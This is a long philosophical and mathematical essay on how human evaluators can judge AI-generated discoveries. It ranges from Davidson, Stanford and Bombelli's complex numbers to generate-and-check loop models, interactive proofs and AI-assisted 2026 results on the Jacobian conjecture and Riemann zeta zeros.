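Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that if translation is possible, talk of different conceptual schemes is overblown. If somebody claims to have found a scheme that is largely true but wholly untranslatable into our language, Davidson replies that we do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from our ability to translate it. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and to state such a condition for a foreign sentence, we have to put the sentence into our own words. Without translation,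 we also could not tell that the strange noises or marks were a language.

Davidson thinks partial failures of translation make sense, but only against a background of agreement. If a friend sees a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, either he has mistaken the boat or he uses the word differently. To decide which, we have to assume that he is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call charity. Davidson concludes that nothing forces us to say whether someone who disagrees with us has different concepts or just different beliefs.

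An evaluator who can translate none of an output has no grounds for calling it a theory, though it might still be a useful tool, like a model that predicts well without explaining anything. Charity, which means interpreting a speaker as mostly right, is risky with a machine. Davidson justifies it as the only way to understand a speaker at all, but an evaluator who extends it to a fluent system may find a deep new meaning in a mistake. She can guard against this by checking whether the meaning she found fits the system's other statements.

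One of Davidson's examples is relevant to AI systems that explain other AI systems' work. In it, we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. A Saturnian tells us what the Plutonian said. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating, or that we had understood the Saturnian correctly. An evaluator who reads a clear summary of a proof they can't follow has the same problem, because the summary may describe something other than the proof.

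Davidson's argument also has a gap. He rightly remarks that Kuhn describes the world before a scientific revolution perfectly well in the language we speak after it. But the people before the revolution did not have our language, and the evaluator is in their position. Davidson says in passing that he will neglect such asymmetries between languages. His argument gives the evaluator reason to think that the new idea will have enough in common with her old ones for her to learn it, but it does not show that she can state it today.

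### Theories that nobody had thought of

The history of science gives philosophers a reason to expect such ideas to exist. Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, studied nineteenth-century theories of heredity and argued that scientists have routinely failed to conceive of alternatives to their own theories. According to Votsis, in *P. Kyle Stanford, Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford claims that the evidence at the time supported those alternatives roughly as well as the accepted theories. Stanford infers that today's theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

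The failure matters because scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors, which works only if the true theory was on the list. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" If a biologist gives one theory a probability of 90 per cent and its only known rival 10 per cent, she leaves nothing for any other theory, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. She could set aside 5 per cent for "something else", but she cannot work out how well it predicts her data without knowing what it is.

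An AI system might propose a theory that nobody in a scientist's field had considered. If Stanford is right, she should not count that against the theory, since the same was true of theories that later succeeded. But most unconsidered proposals are wrong. Stanford's argument also applies to the AI's theory after it passes its tests, because that theory may have rivals nobody has thought of. A critic could reply that parts of old theories often survive in new ones, so scientists may be right to trust those parts, but it is hard to say in advance which parts will survive.

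### Cardano's formula

The history of mathematics has a case in which people checked a result with old concepts after reaching it through a concept they thought meaningless. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano published a method for solving cubic equations. For equations of the form x³ = cx + d, *Dave's Short Course* gives it as

x = ∛(d/2 + √e) + ∛(d/2 − √e), where e = (d/2)² − (c/3)³.

To see why it works, write x as u + v. Multiplying out gives (u + v)³ = 3uv(u + v) + u³ + v³, so x solves the equation whenever 3uv = c and u³ + v³ = d. These two conditions fix the sum and the product of u³ and v³, and anyone who can solve a quadratic equation can find two numbers from their sum and product.

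Now take x³ = 15x + 4. Half of 4 is 2 and a third of 15 is 5, so e = 2² − 5³ = −121, and the formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

No number that Cardano recognised has a negative square. With x² + 1 = 0 he could simply have concluded that there was no solution, but this equation has one, since 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4. He decided that his formula did not apply to such cases. About thirty years later the engineer Rafael Bombelli tried calculating with √−1 anyway, treating it as a quantity whose square is −1. He found that

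(2 + √−1)³ = 8 + 12√−1 − 6 − √−1 = 2 + 11√−1 = 2 + √−121.

So 2 + √−1 is a cube root of 2 + √−121, and likewise 2 − √−1 is a cube root of 2 − √−121. The formula then gives (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4.

Substituting 4 into the equation shows that 4 is right, but this is weak evidence for √−1, because the check doesn't depend on how the answer was found. Anyone could have found 4 by trying small whole numbers. Using the method again gives better evidence. For x³ = 30x + 36, e is 18² − 10³ = −676, the cube roots are 3 + √−1 and 3 − √−1, and the answer is 6, which is correct because 6³ = 216 = 180 + 36. A sceptic who thinks the method is nonsense now has to explain why it keeps giving correct answers.

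Allowing √−1 also leads to answers that are harder to guess. Every number except zero then has three cube roots, and using the other cube roots to solve the first equation gives −2 + √3 and −2 − √3. Both are negative, which would have bothered some sixteenth-century readers, but they are real numbers, and ordinary multiplication confirms that they solve the equation. None of these checks uses √−1. A test inside the old framework can therefore support a concept outside it, as long as the concept produces answers that people can state and check without using the concept.

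The checks do not show that √−1 is a number, or that calculating with it never leads to a contradiction. The familiar rule √a × √b = √(ab), which holds for positive numbers, fails here, because applying it to √−1 × √−1 gives √1, which is 1 and not −1. Bombelli's readers could not have learned which other rules were safe just by solving more cubics. They could reasonably treat √−1 as a calculating trick, and according to *A Brief History*, mathematicians fully accepted such numbers only in the 1800s.

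In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of ordinary numbers, with (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc). Then (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0), which corresponds to −1, so (0, 1) serves as √−1. Any contradiction in the arithmetic of pairs would also be a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, so the arithmetic of complex numbers is consistent if ordinary arithmetic is.

Fodor could cite this as support for his view, since Hamilton built the new concept entirely from old ones, and Cardano could have followed every step of the definition. But it took almost three hundred years for anyone to write it down. Until then, the only justification for using √−1 was that it worked, and mathematicians would have lost a great deal if they had refused to use it without a proper definition.

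### Learning and persuasion

An evaluator who takes up a new concept usually changes some of her standards along with it, so her later approval is poor evidence that she was right to. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why she can't settle the matter beforehand either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot know what it will be like for her, and becoming one will change her preferences. According to Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, Paul thinks that such a choice can be rational only if we value discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out well.

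That may be a good reason for a scientist to spend a month working inside a strange framework, but it is no reason to believe the framework. Nor is the fact that she likes it once she is there. In Paul's best-known example, a person chooses whether to become a vampire, and new vampires might be pleased with their decision because the change altered their preferences.

Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change, which she calls aspiration. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, quotes her definition of it as a rational process by which people work to care about something new. Someone might study classical music because she suspects that there is more in it than she can hear. She cannot yet say what its value is, but she knows that her grasp of it is defective and wants to improve it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that this gives her a special kind of reason.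 An evaluator can likewise have good reason to study a machine's concept before she can judge it. But this doesn't show that the concept is worth understanding, since a recruit to a cult also knows that he understands only part of the doctrine and may work hard to learn the rest.

Fodor's requirement that evidence must support the content of what someone learns is more help here, even if his larger argument fails. It suggests a criterion. An evaluator has learned a concept, and has not merely been talked into it, if using it lets her answer questions that she could not answer before, when

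- she can check the answers without relying on the concept,
- she, or someone independent of the system, chose the questions, and
- a mistaken concept would probably have led to wrong answers.

Bombelli's method passes, because a reader who doubted it could write down a cubic with a known solution, hide the solution from a colleague, and see whether the colleague could recover it using √−1. Testing chess players on new positions after they have studied an engine's ideas works the same way. The condition about mistaken concepts is the easiest to neglect. One way to apply it is to have the system argue just as fluently for a concept known to be wrong. If the evaluator finds both concepts equally enlightening, her sense of enlightenment is very little evidence that a concept is right.

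The criterion supports using a concept but does not guarantee that it is true. Kepler's *vis motrix* belonged to a programme that worked, but he thought the Sun's influence kept the planets moving. Newton later used gravity to explain why their velocity changes. If Stanford is right, many concepts that meet the criterion today will need similar repairs.

A concept that fails may also deserve another chance, as the Copernican system did. In 1543 a reasonable astronomer could have kept working with that system without yet believing it, as Callard's music student keeps listening. In fields where nobody can check an answer without using the disputed concept, such as much of the theory of economic growth, an evaluator may never get from working with the concept to believing it.

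## Mathematical models of loops that generate and check

A discovery loop produces a particular result only if the system proposes it and the evaluator accepts it. If each step has a probability, mathematicians can calculate what the loop will find if it runs for long enough, and how many wrong results it will accept along the way.

An early model treats discovery as coupon collecting. In *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017), an explorer tries to find every member of a fixed set and receives one at random at each step, possibly one she already has. If the set has 100 equally likely members, she will have about 63 after 100 draws and 87 after 200. The slowdown resembles the later part of the historical record of discoveries of mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets, though the model leaves out the accelerating growth at the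 start.

An unreliable instrument can help someone who is trying to find the members of a set. If she already has the common members, she will learn of a rare one sooner when the instrument sometimes mistakes a common member for it. This works only because every possible report refers to a real member of the set, whereas in most of science a false report refers to something that does not exist.

### The NOVA model

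The NOVA model of Avestimehr and colleagues also has a fixed set of things to find, but it allows for wrong candidates. It uses these symbols:

- 𝒳 is the candidate space, which contains everything the system might propose, right or wrong.
- K is the set of valid items within 𝒳.
- Qₜ(x) is the probability that a candidate generated in round t is x.
- rₜ,ₖ is the probability that the evaluator accepts the valid item k if the system proposes it in round t.
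- δₜ is the false-acceptance rate, the probability that she accepts a candidate given that it is invalid.

For a mathematical conjecture, 𝒳 might be all the texts someone could write in Lean, and K those that correctly prove the conjecture. With Lean as the judge, r is 1 and δ is 0, while for a drug assay r is below 1 and δ is above 0.

Suppose that K is finite and that the archive starts without errors. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the loop will eventually find every valid item and archive nothing else if four conditions hold.

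1. The loop never loses a genuine find. If Kₜ⁺ is the set of valid items in the archive at round t, then Kₜ⁺ ⊆ Kₜ₊₁⁺.
2. Every missing item keeps getting chances. The probability that k turns up in a batch of N candidates is 1 − (1 − Qₜ(k))ᴺ, and for as long as k is missing, these probabilities must add up to infinity over the rounds.
3. The evaluator never rules a valid item out. There is some number r_min > 0 such that rₜ,ₖ ≥ r_min for every missing item k.
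4. There are no false acceptances, so δₜ = 0 in every round.

The second condition can hold even when the chance in each round is tiny, since a constant chance of one in a million adds up to infinity if the loop runs forever. A chance that halves every round fails the condition, because the total never exceeds twice the first chance. When the second and third conditions both hold, the chances that the system proposes a missing item and the evaluator accepts it also add up to infinity, so this eventually happens with probability 1.

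Even if a loop is certain to find an item eventually, the search can take a long time. If the system proposes the item once in a billion candidates and the evaluator accepts it one time in ten, the loop will need ten billion candidates on average.

### The sceptic's claim as a probability of zero

In this model, the sceptic claims that rₜ,ₖ = 0 for every valid item outside the evaluator's prior framework. If so, the third condition fails and the item never enters the archive, however often the system proposes it. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a similar case, in which testing a very novel scientific hypothesis may take years or need instruments that nobody has built, so the probability of accepting it is close to zero.

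But the sceptic needs the probability that the evaluator accepts the item to be exactly zero. A reluctant evaluator who accepts a strange result one time in a thousand still satisfies the third condition, and one who lets a calculation or an assay decide may satisfy it easily. So the sceptic's claim has to be checked separately in each field, by finding out whether any test in use there could pass the item.

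The model is too generous to evaluators who judge by reading, though. An evaluator with a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a true idea is guaranteed to accept it eventually only if every showing is a fresh chance. Someone who has dismissed an idea as absurd will probably dismiss it faster the second time, and by the tenth she may have stopped reading. Her probability of accepting it then falls towards zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

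### What the generator can reach

Even an open-minded evaluator can accept only items that the generator proposes. The support of the generator Qₜ is the set of items it has a nonzero probability of producing. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if retraining never adds anything to the support, the archive can never contain a valid item from outside the support of the original generator, Q₀. This limit comes from the system and doesn't depend on the evaluator's concepts.

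Taken literally, the limit hardly constrains a language model, which gives some probability to nearly any text. In practice, the constraint comes from the model's *effective* support, meaning the items it has a reasonable chance of producing with the computing power available. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, its chance of producing the whole proof in one attempt is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

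Retraining can also narrow what the system proposes. Suppose a valid idea starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per round, and each retraining on the accepted results makes it 10 per cent less likely. Its chances over infinitely many rounds add up to only 1 in 100, so it will probably never appear. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in can happen whenever the loop keeps favouring what it has already accepted. Their remedy is to pull each new generator back towards a fixed base distribution, for instance by continuing to train on the original data. Every item in the base distribution then keeps a minimum chance of being proposed, but adding items that the base distribution lacks requires outside input, such as a person's suggestion.

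Even with the remedy, later discoveries take more candidates than earlier ones. If the chance of producing the j-th easiest result is proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1, then the number of candidates needed for D discoveries grows like D^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many candidates. The model assumes this pattern, and real fields may not follow it.

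The hard results also come mixed with errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a narrow frontier of conjectures that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If one in five of these conjectures is true, a model that outputs them all as true will make four errors for every discovery, and only a test can tell the discoveries from the errors.

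### How false acceptances build up

No laboratory test has a false-acceptance rate of exactly zero, so the useful question is how high the rate can safely be. The answer depends on how rare new valid results have become. Let

- M be the probability that a candidate is valid and not yet in the archive,
- U be the probability that it is invalid,
- r be the probability that the evaluator accepts a new valid candidate,
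- δ be the false-acceptance rate, and
- f be the largest share of wrong results she will tolerate among the new ones she accepts.

If duplicates within a batch are rare, a batch of N candidates adds about N·r·M genuine results and N·δ·U wrong ones. The share of wrong results is therefore

δU / (rM + δU).

For this to be at most f, δU must be at most f·r·M + f·δU, or equivalently δU(1 − f) ≤ f·r·M. The highest tolerable false-acceptance rate is therefore

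δ* = r·M·f / (U(1 − f)).

Suppose that the evaluator accepts 90 per cent of new valid candidates (r = 0.9), that half of all candidates are invalid (U = 0.5), and that she tolerates one wrong result in every ten she accepts (f = 0.1). If one candidate in a thousand is new and valid (M = 0.001), her false-acceptance rate can be at most 0.0002. Once the easy results have been found and only one candidate in a million is new and valid (M = 0.000001), it can be at most 0.0000002.

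Out of ten million candidates, five million are invalid. If her checking stays as it was, she accepts invalid candidates at a rate of 0.0002, which comes to 1,000. In the early period there are also 10,000 new valid candidates, of which she accepts 9,000, so a tenth of her new results are wrong. In the later period there are ten new valid candidates, and she accepts nine of them along with another 1,000 invalid ones, so more than 99 per cent of what she adds to the archive is wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

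She could run a second check. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, only 4 in 100 million invalid candidates will pass both, which is strict enough. But two readers who share a blind spot will make the same mistake.

In *The Novelty Ceiling*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that a learned evaluator gives no reliable signal beyond a certain distance from its training data. That distance depends on the spread of the data and on how many distinctions the evaluator can draw, and neither a larger model nor a longer run extends it. A proof checker has no such limit because it applies fixed rules instead of learning from examples.

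### Why checking can be easier than finding

Stricter checking is practical only if it takes less work than the search, and for many problems it seems to take far less. One example is the question of whether three colours are enough to colour a map of 100 countries so that neighbours differ. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to colour the map, but anyone can check a given colouring by looking at fewer than 300 borders.

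Computer scientists put such questions in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, such as the colouring, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Formal proofs are certificates too. Most computer scientists conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that no polynomial-time method can find certificates for all questions in NP. In these terms, Simon's scheme of a generator and a test works best where the test is quick and the generator is good.

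If a powerful system reports that a map has no three-colouring, or exactly 4,812 of them, there may be no short certificate to check. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with modest computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may give false answers. The verifier chooses some questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

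A small case of one protocol, the *sum-check*, shows how this works. The prover claims to know how many ways there are to make the formula "x or y" true, where x and y are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is

g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

The verifier could easily add four terms, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them. So she proceeds differently.

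1. The prover claims that the total is 3. She asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as an unknown. An honest prover sends g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1. She puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The expression x + 1 now gives 6, so the prover is committed to g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 6. She asks for g(5, y) with y left unknown, and an honest prover sends 5 − 4y. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6.
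3. She picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's expression gives 5 − 28 = −23. She works out g(5,7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 herself, and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims the total is 4. It has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1, instead of the true line, x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these cross at x = 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim. At x = 5 its line gives 11, while the true sum is 6. To defend 11, it might send 5 + y instead of the true line, 5 − 4y. At y = 7 the prover's line gives 12, but the verifier calculates −23 and rejects the claim. A lying prover succeeds at most about 2 times in 101, and the verifier can make that chance as small as she likes by choosing random numbers from a wider range.

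With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 such rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions. For longer formulas, the prover sends curves of low degree instead of lines, and both sides work with remainders modulo a large prime to keep the numbers short. In 1990, soon after Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One problem in this class is deciding who can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind, so the theorem is written IP = PSPACE.

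So an evaluator can be justified in accepting an answer that she could not have found, from a system she does not trust, without knowing why it is right. The theorem does not show that any AI system can act as the prover, because an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computation to answer her questions. It also applies only to formally stated questions. In *Limits of Truth*, Pesce (2026) argues that checking an answer requires fewer resources than producing one however far ahead the machine is, and that what people lose is discernment, their own ability to judge whether an answer is right. The claim about resources is too general. A system could propose a drug in a second, but it would take twenty years to find out whether the drug is safe for twenty years.

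### What a perfect checker cannot sort

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced a machine-verified equation involving π, the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function. The equation's mathematical content is 1 + 1 = 2, but a proof checker accepts it just as it would accept an important theorem.

In one model, the valuable statements are an unknown subset of the valid ones, and the existing literature records a fraction α of them. The checker tests only validity, so a generator has to learn from examples which statements are valuable. With the checker, a generator can go through every valid statement and so cover all the valuable ones without asserting anything false. Without a checker, in some cases no generator can do this.

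They also calculate, for one family of cases, how being selective limits a generator. A generator that produces only finitely many worthless truths can be sure of reaching at most α/2 of the valuable statements, where α is the share of them in the literature. One that keeps producing worthless truths forever, even at a rate that shrinks towards zero, can reach 1 − α/2. If the literature holds a fifth of the valuable statements, these shares are 10 and 90 per cent. The result describes infinite runs and doesn't predict what a loop will achieve in a year, but it gives a reason not to build a loop that proposes only what resembles past successes.

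### Reaching the truth without recognising it

Meno asked how he would know if he came across the answer. In some cases he would not know, even though he had it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She says yes after seeing one black raven and changes her answer only if she sees a raven of another colour. She is right from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise becomes right when she sees an exception. She therefore ends up with the right answer and keeps it, but if all ravens are black, she can never be certain. A colleague who refuses to generalise would never give the right answer in that case. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) contrasts the ornithologist's kind of success, identification in the limit, with finite identification, in which the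 learner also knows for certain that the conjecture is true.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that no general method can always tell when a learner's answer is final. For example, a learner can judge whether a computer program will ever stop by running it, answering "no" until it stops, and answering "yes" from then on. The learner is eventually right about every program and changes its answer at most once. If a procedure could always name a time after which the answer would not change, anyone could wait until then, read the answer, and know whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so a procedure that always names such a time cannot exist.

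One such program tests the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the learner is right from the start to guess that the program never stops, but running it for longer will never confirm this. A mathematician might still establish that it never stops by proving the conjecture. Lu rules out a single method that works for every program, but leaves open what people can learn about a particular one.

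*Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) works out exactly which questions about the average of a stream of measurements a computer can settle after finitely many mistakes, without needing to know which mistake was the last. One is whether the true average is a fraction, and if so, which one. The program goes down a list of all fractions, picks the first one that fits the data within a shrinking margin of error, and answers "not a fraction" if it has to look too far down the list. If the average is really 1/3, then with probability 1 the program makes only finitely many mistakes before it settles on 1/3.

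The ornithologist has some justification for today's answer because she has good reason to trust her method, but the method gives her no special assurance that this answer is right. Most general claims in experimental science are in the same position. NOVA's coverage theorem is similar. The loop eventually finds every valid item, but the theorem gives the evaluator no way to tell when she has reached the last one.

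Lu also shows when a learner can know that it has finished. Suppose a hidden rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Both "add the last two digits" and "take the third digit from the end" fit these answers. The third question added no information because the first two answers already determined its answer. If the learner instead asks about 1, 2 and 4, each question isolates one digit, and the three answers fix the rule for every number. An evaluator who counts how many tests a hypothesis has passed should therefore also ask how many of them could have come out differently, given the earlier results.

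### A fixed space of candidates

Lu's learner can be certain only because it knows in advance what kind of rule it is looking for. Suppose the hidden rule *multiplies* the last two digits. The answers for 1, 2 and 4 are then all 0, so the learner concludes that the answer is always 0, but the answer for 3 is 1. If someone asks about 3, the learner will find that none of its rules fits, but it cannot state the right one.

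All these models share this limitation. The explorer's set of coupons, NOVA's candidate space and the list of fractions are fixed before the loop begins. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that NOVA does not capture conceptual reframing. If the candidates are texts, the space contains a definition of every concept anyone could write down, but that helps the evaluator no more than the potential to learn "seven" helps Carey's two-year-olds to count. NOVA lets the evaluator's acceptance probabilities change from round to round, so it can represent her starting to accept what she used to reject, but it does not model how she came to understand it.

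*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a formal sign that a set of concepts is inadequate. The sign appears when the old concepts can fit each part of the evidence separately, but the separate fits cannot all agree where they overlap while keeping established results. One anomalous measurement isn't enough. A loop could watch for this pattern and report it to the evaluator, who would then know that she probably needs a new concept without knowing what it is.

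## Mathematical proofs found with AI in 2026

Formal proof comes closest to the error-free checking that the NOVA theorem requires, so mathematics is a good place to look for a result that went beyond its evaluators' concepts. Between July and November 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The amount of human help varied, and the checking ranged from a few lines of arithmetic to programs that processed 17 million lines of code.

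### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The map that sends x to x² has no inverse, because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1.

The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and it is zero where the map folds or crushes space. For the map that sends x to x², it is the slope, 2x, which is zero at x = 0. For the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. The Jacobian conjecture is that every such map does.

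There is little record of what experts expected of the Jacobian conjecture. According to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both announced proofs that turned out to contain errors, so they presumably believed the conjecture. Computers had confirmed it for maps of two variables up to degree 100. But a contributor to the website Math Stack Exchange remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could simply write down a counterexample.

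On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one on X. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that the model worked on it during the World Cup final. Alpöge did not at first describe his prompts, so it is unclear how much he guided the search. The map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

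f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Working that out by hand is tedious, but a computer algebra program does it at once, and every term except −2 cancels. To show that the map has no inverse, *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Take the second. Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

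f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

So the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because a map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The formula, like the factors of 8,633, is an unforeseen result that is hard to find and easy to check. The bare claim that the conjecture is false is a better candidate for an initially rejected result, since a mathematician trying to prove the conjecture would probably have denied it. But hardly anyone seems to have written down how confident they were.

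People began to explain the formula almost immediately. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, published "A digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture counterexample" on his blog on 21 July. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) lists Tao's post among several that tried to understand a geometric picture which Andy Jiang, also using AI, had posted the day before. In terms of school algebra, the picture is that the map multiplies polynomials. Each input stands for a way of splitting a cubic in two variables, s and t, into a linear factor, xs + (1 + xy)t, and a quadratic one. The output gives the coefficients of their product,

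(f₃/2)s³ + s²t + (f₂/2)st² + f₁t³.

For the output (−1/4, 0, 0) this is s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Any of the three factors can be the linear one, and the product of the other two is then the quadratic, so three inputs give the same output.

The determinant is constant because the inputs cover only splits whose two factors have no common root. Near such a split, a small change to the cubic determines a small change in each factor. The determinant is therefore never zero, and a polynomial over the complex numbers that is never zero must be constant. The blog posts addressed the remaining question of why three unrestricted numbers are enough to label all these splits.

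This explanation needs only concepts that algebraists had in 1939. Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, rebuilt the example without AI in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. A former student had pointed out to him that f₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which no component of an invertible polynomial map can do. So he started with a polynomial that factors, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two others to go with it, making the simplest choice at every step. He arrived at Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the coordinates.

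This suggests that specialists could have found the counterexample decades ago, though van den Essen knew that one existed and what it looked like. The shorter polynomial x + x²y also belongs to a three-dimensional counterexample. He had at first assumed that this was too much to hope for, and realised his mistake only after he had finished.

Others soon extended the result. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) constructed maps that send as many typical points as one likes to the same point. Gao supplied the main idea, and Claude helped with the proofs.

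### An AI proof and a simpler human one

The other cases concern the Riemann zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1 it is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it has a standard extension to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many complex numbers whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that β is always 1/2, which would keep the waves as small as they can be. The points with real part 1/2 form the *critical line*.

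G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that more than a third do, and by 2026 the highest proven proportion was about 41.7 per cent. In August 2026, Anthropic published a paper by an unreleased version of Claude that raised it to 67.25 per cent. This doesn't bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much closer, since even a proven proportion of 100 per cent would allow rare exceptions.

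The human contribution was small, but accounts of it differ. The paper, which lists Claude as its author, credits Jarred Sumner of Anthropic with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, people offered little more than encouragement while Claude tried 650 ideas that failed. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, then verified the proof.

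Youness Lamzouri, who works on the zeta function at the University of Lorraine, gave up on the paper after a couple of hours. "It was too complicated — it was not human," he said in Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. He turned to the earlier articles it drew on and saw a more direct route.

The route starts from a counting method that Hugh Montgomery used in 1973. A zero is *simple* if it occurs only once, unlike the zero of (x − 3)², which occurs twice. If there are N zeros, counting repeats, and P ordered pairs of zeros that coincide, including each zero paired with itself, then at least 2N − P zeros are simple. A simple zero adds one pair to P, a double zero four and a triple zero nine. For example, with eight simple zeros and one double zero, N is 10 and P is 8 + 4 = 12, so the formula gives at least 8 simple zeros.

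Montgomery could not count the coinciding pairs directly, so he estimated a weighted sum over all pairs of zeros instead. This substitution is valid if no pair has a negative weight, which Montgomery could ensure only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Later mathematicians looked for weights that would stay positive wherever the zeros were. Lamzouri notes in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) that no suitable weights exist.

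Lamzouri's own idea was to allow individual weights to be negative. For a large class of weights, he proved that the number of zeros that are both simple and on the critical line is at least 2N minus the weighted sum. When N is large, the sum is at most about 1.3275N, so at least about 0.6725N zeros have both properties. Claude had reached the same figure with a matrix that had about as many rows as there are zeros. Lamzouri's version also gave two results that were not in Claude's paper, one of which is that at most 11.24 per cent of the zeros are neither simple nor on the line. The company Axiom Math checked his work in Lean.

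Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, found that the two key ingredients of Claude's proof had been in print for more than two decades, and asked whether someone could have combined them 26 years earlier. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. This is consistent with Ye's finding if the new idea was to combine the two ingredients.

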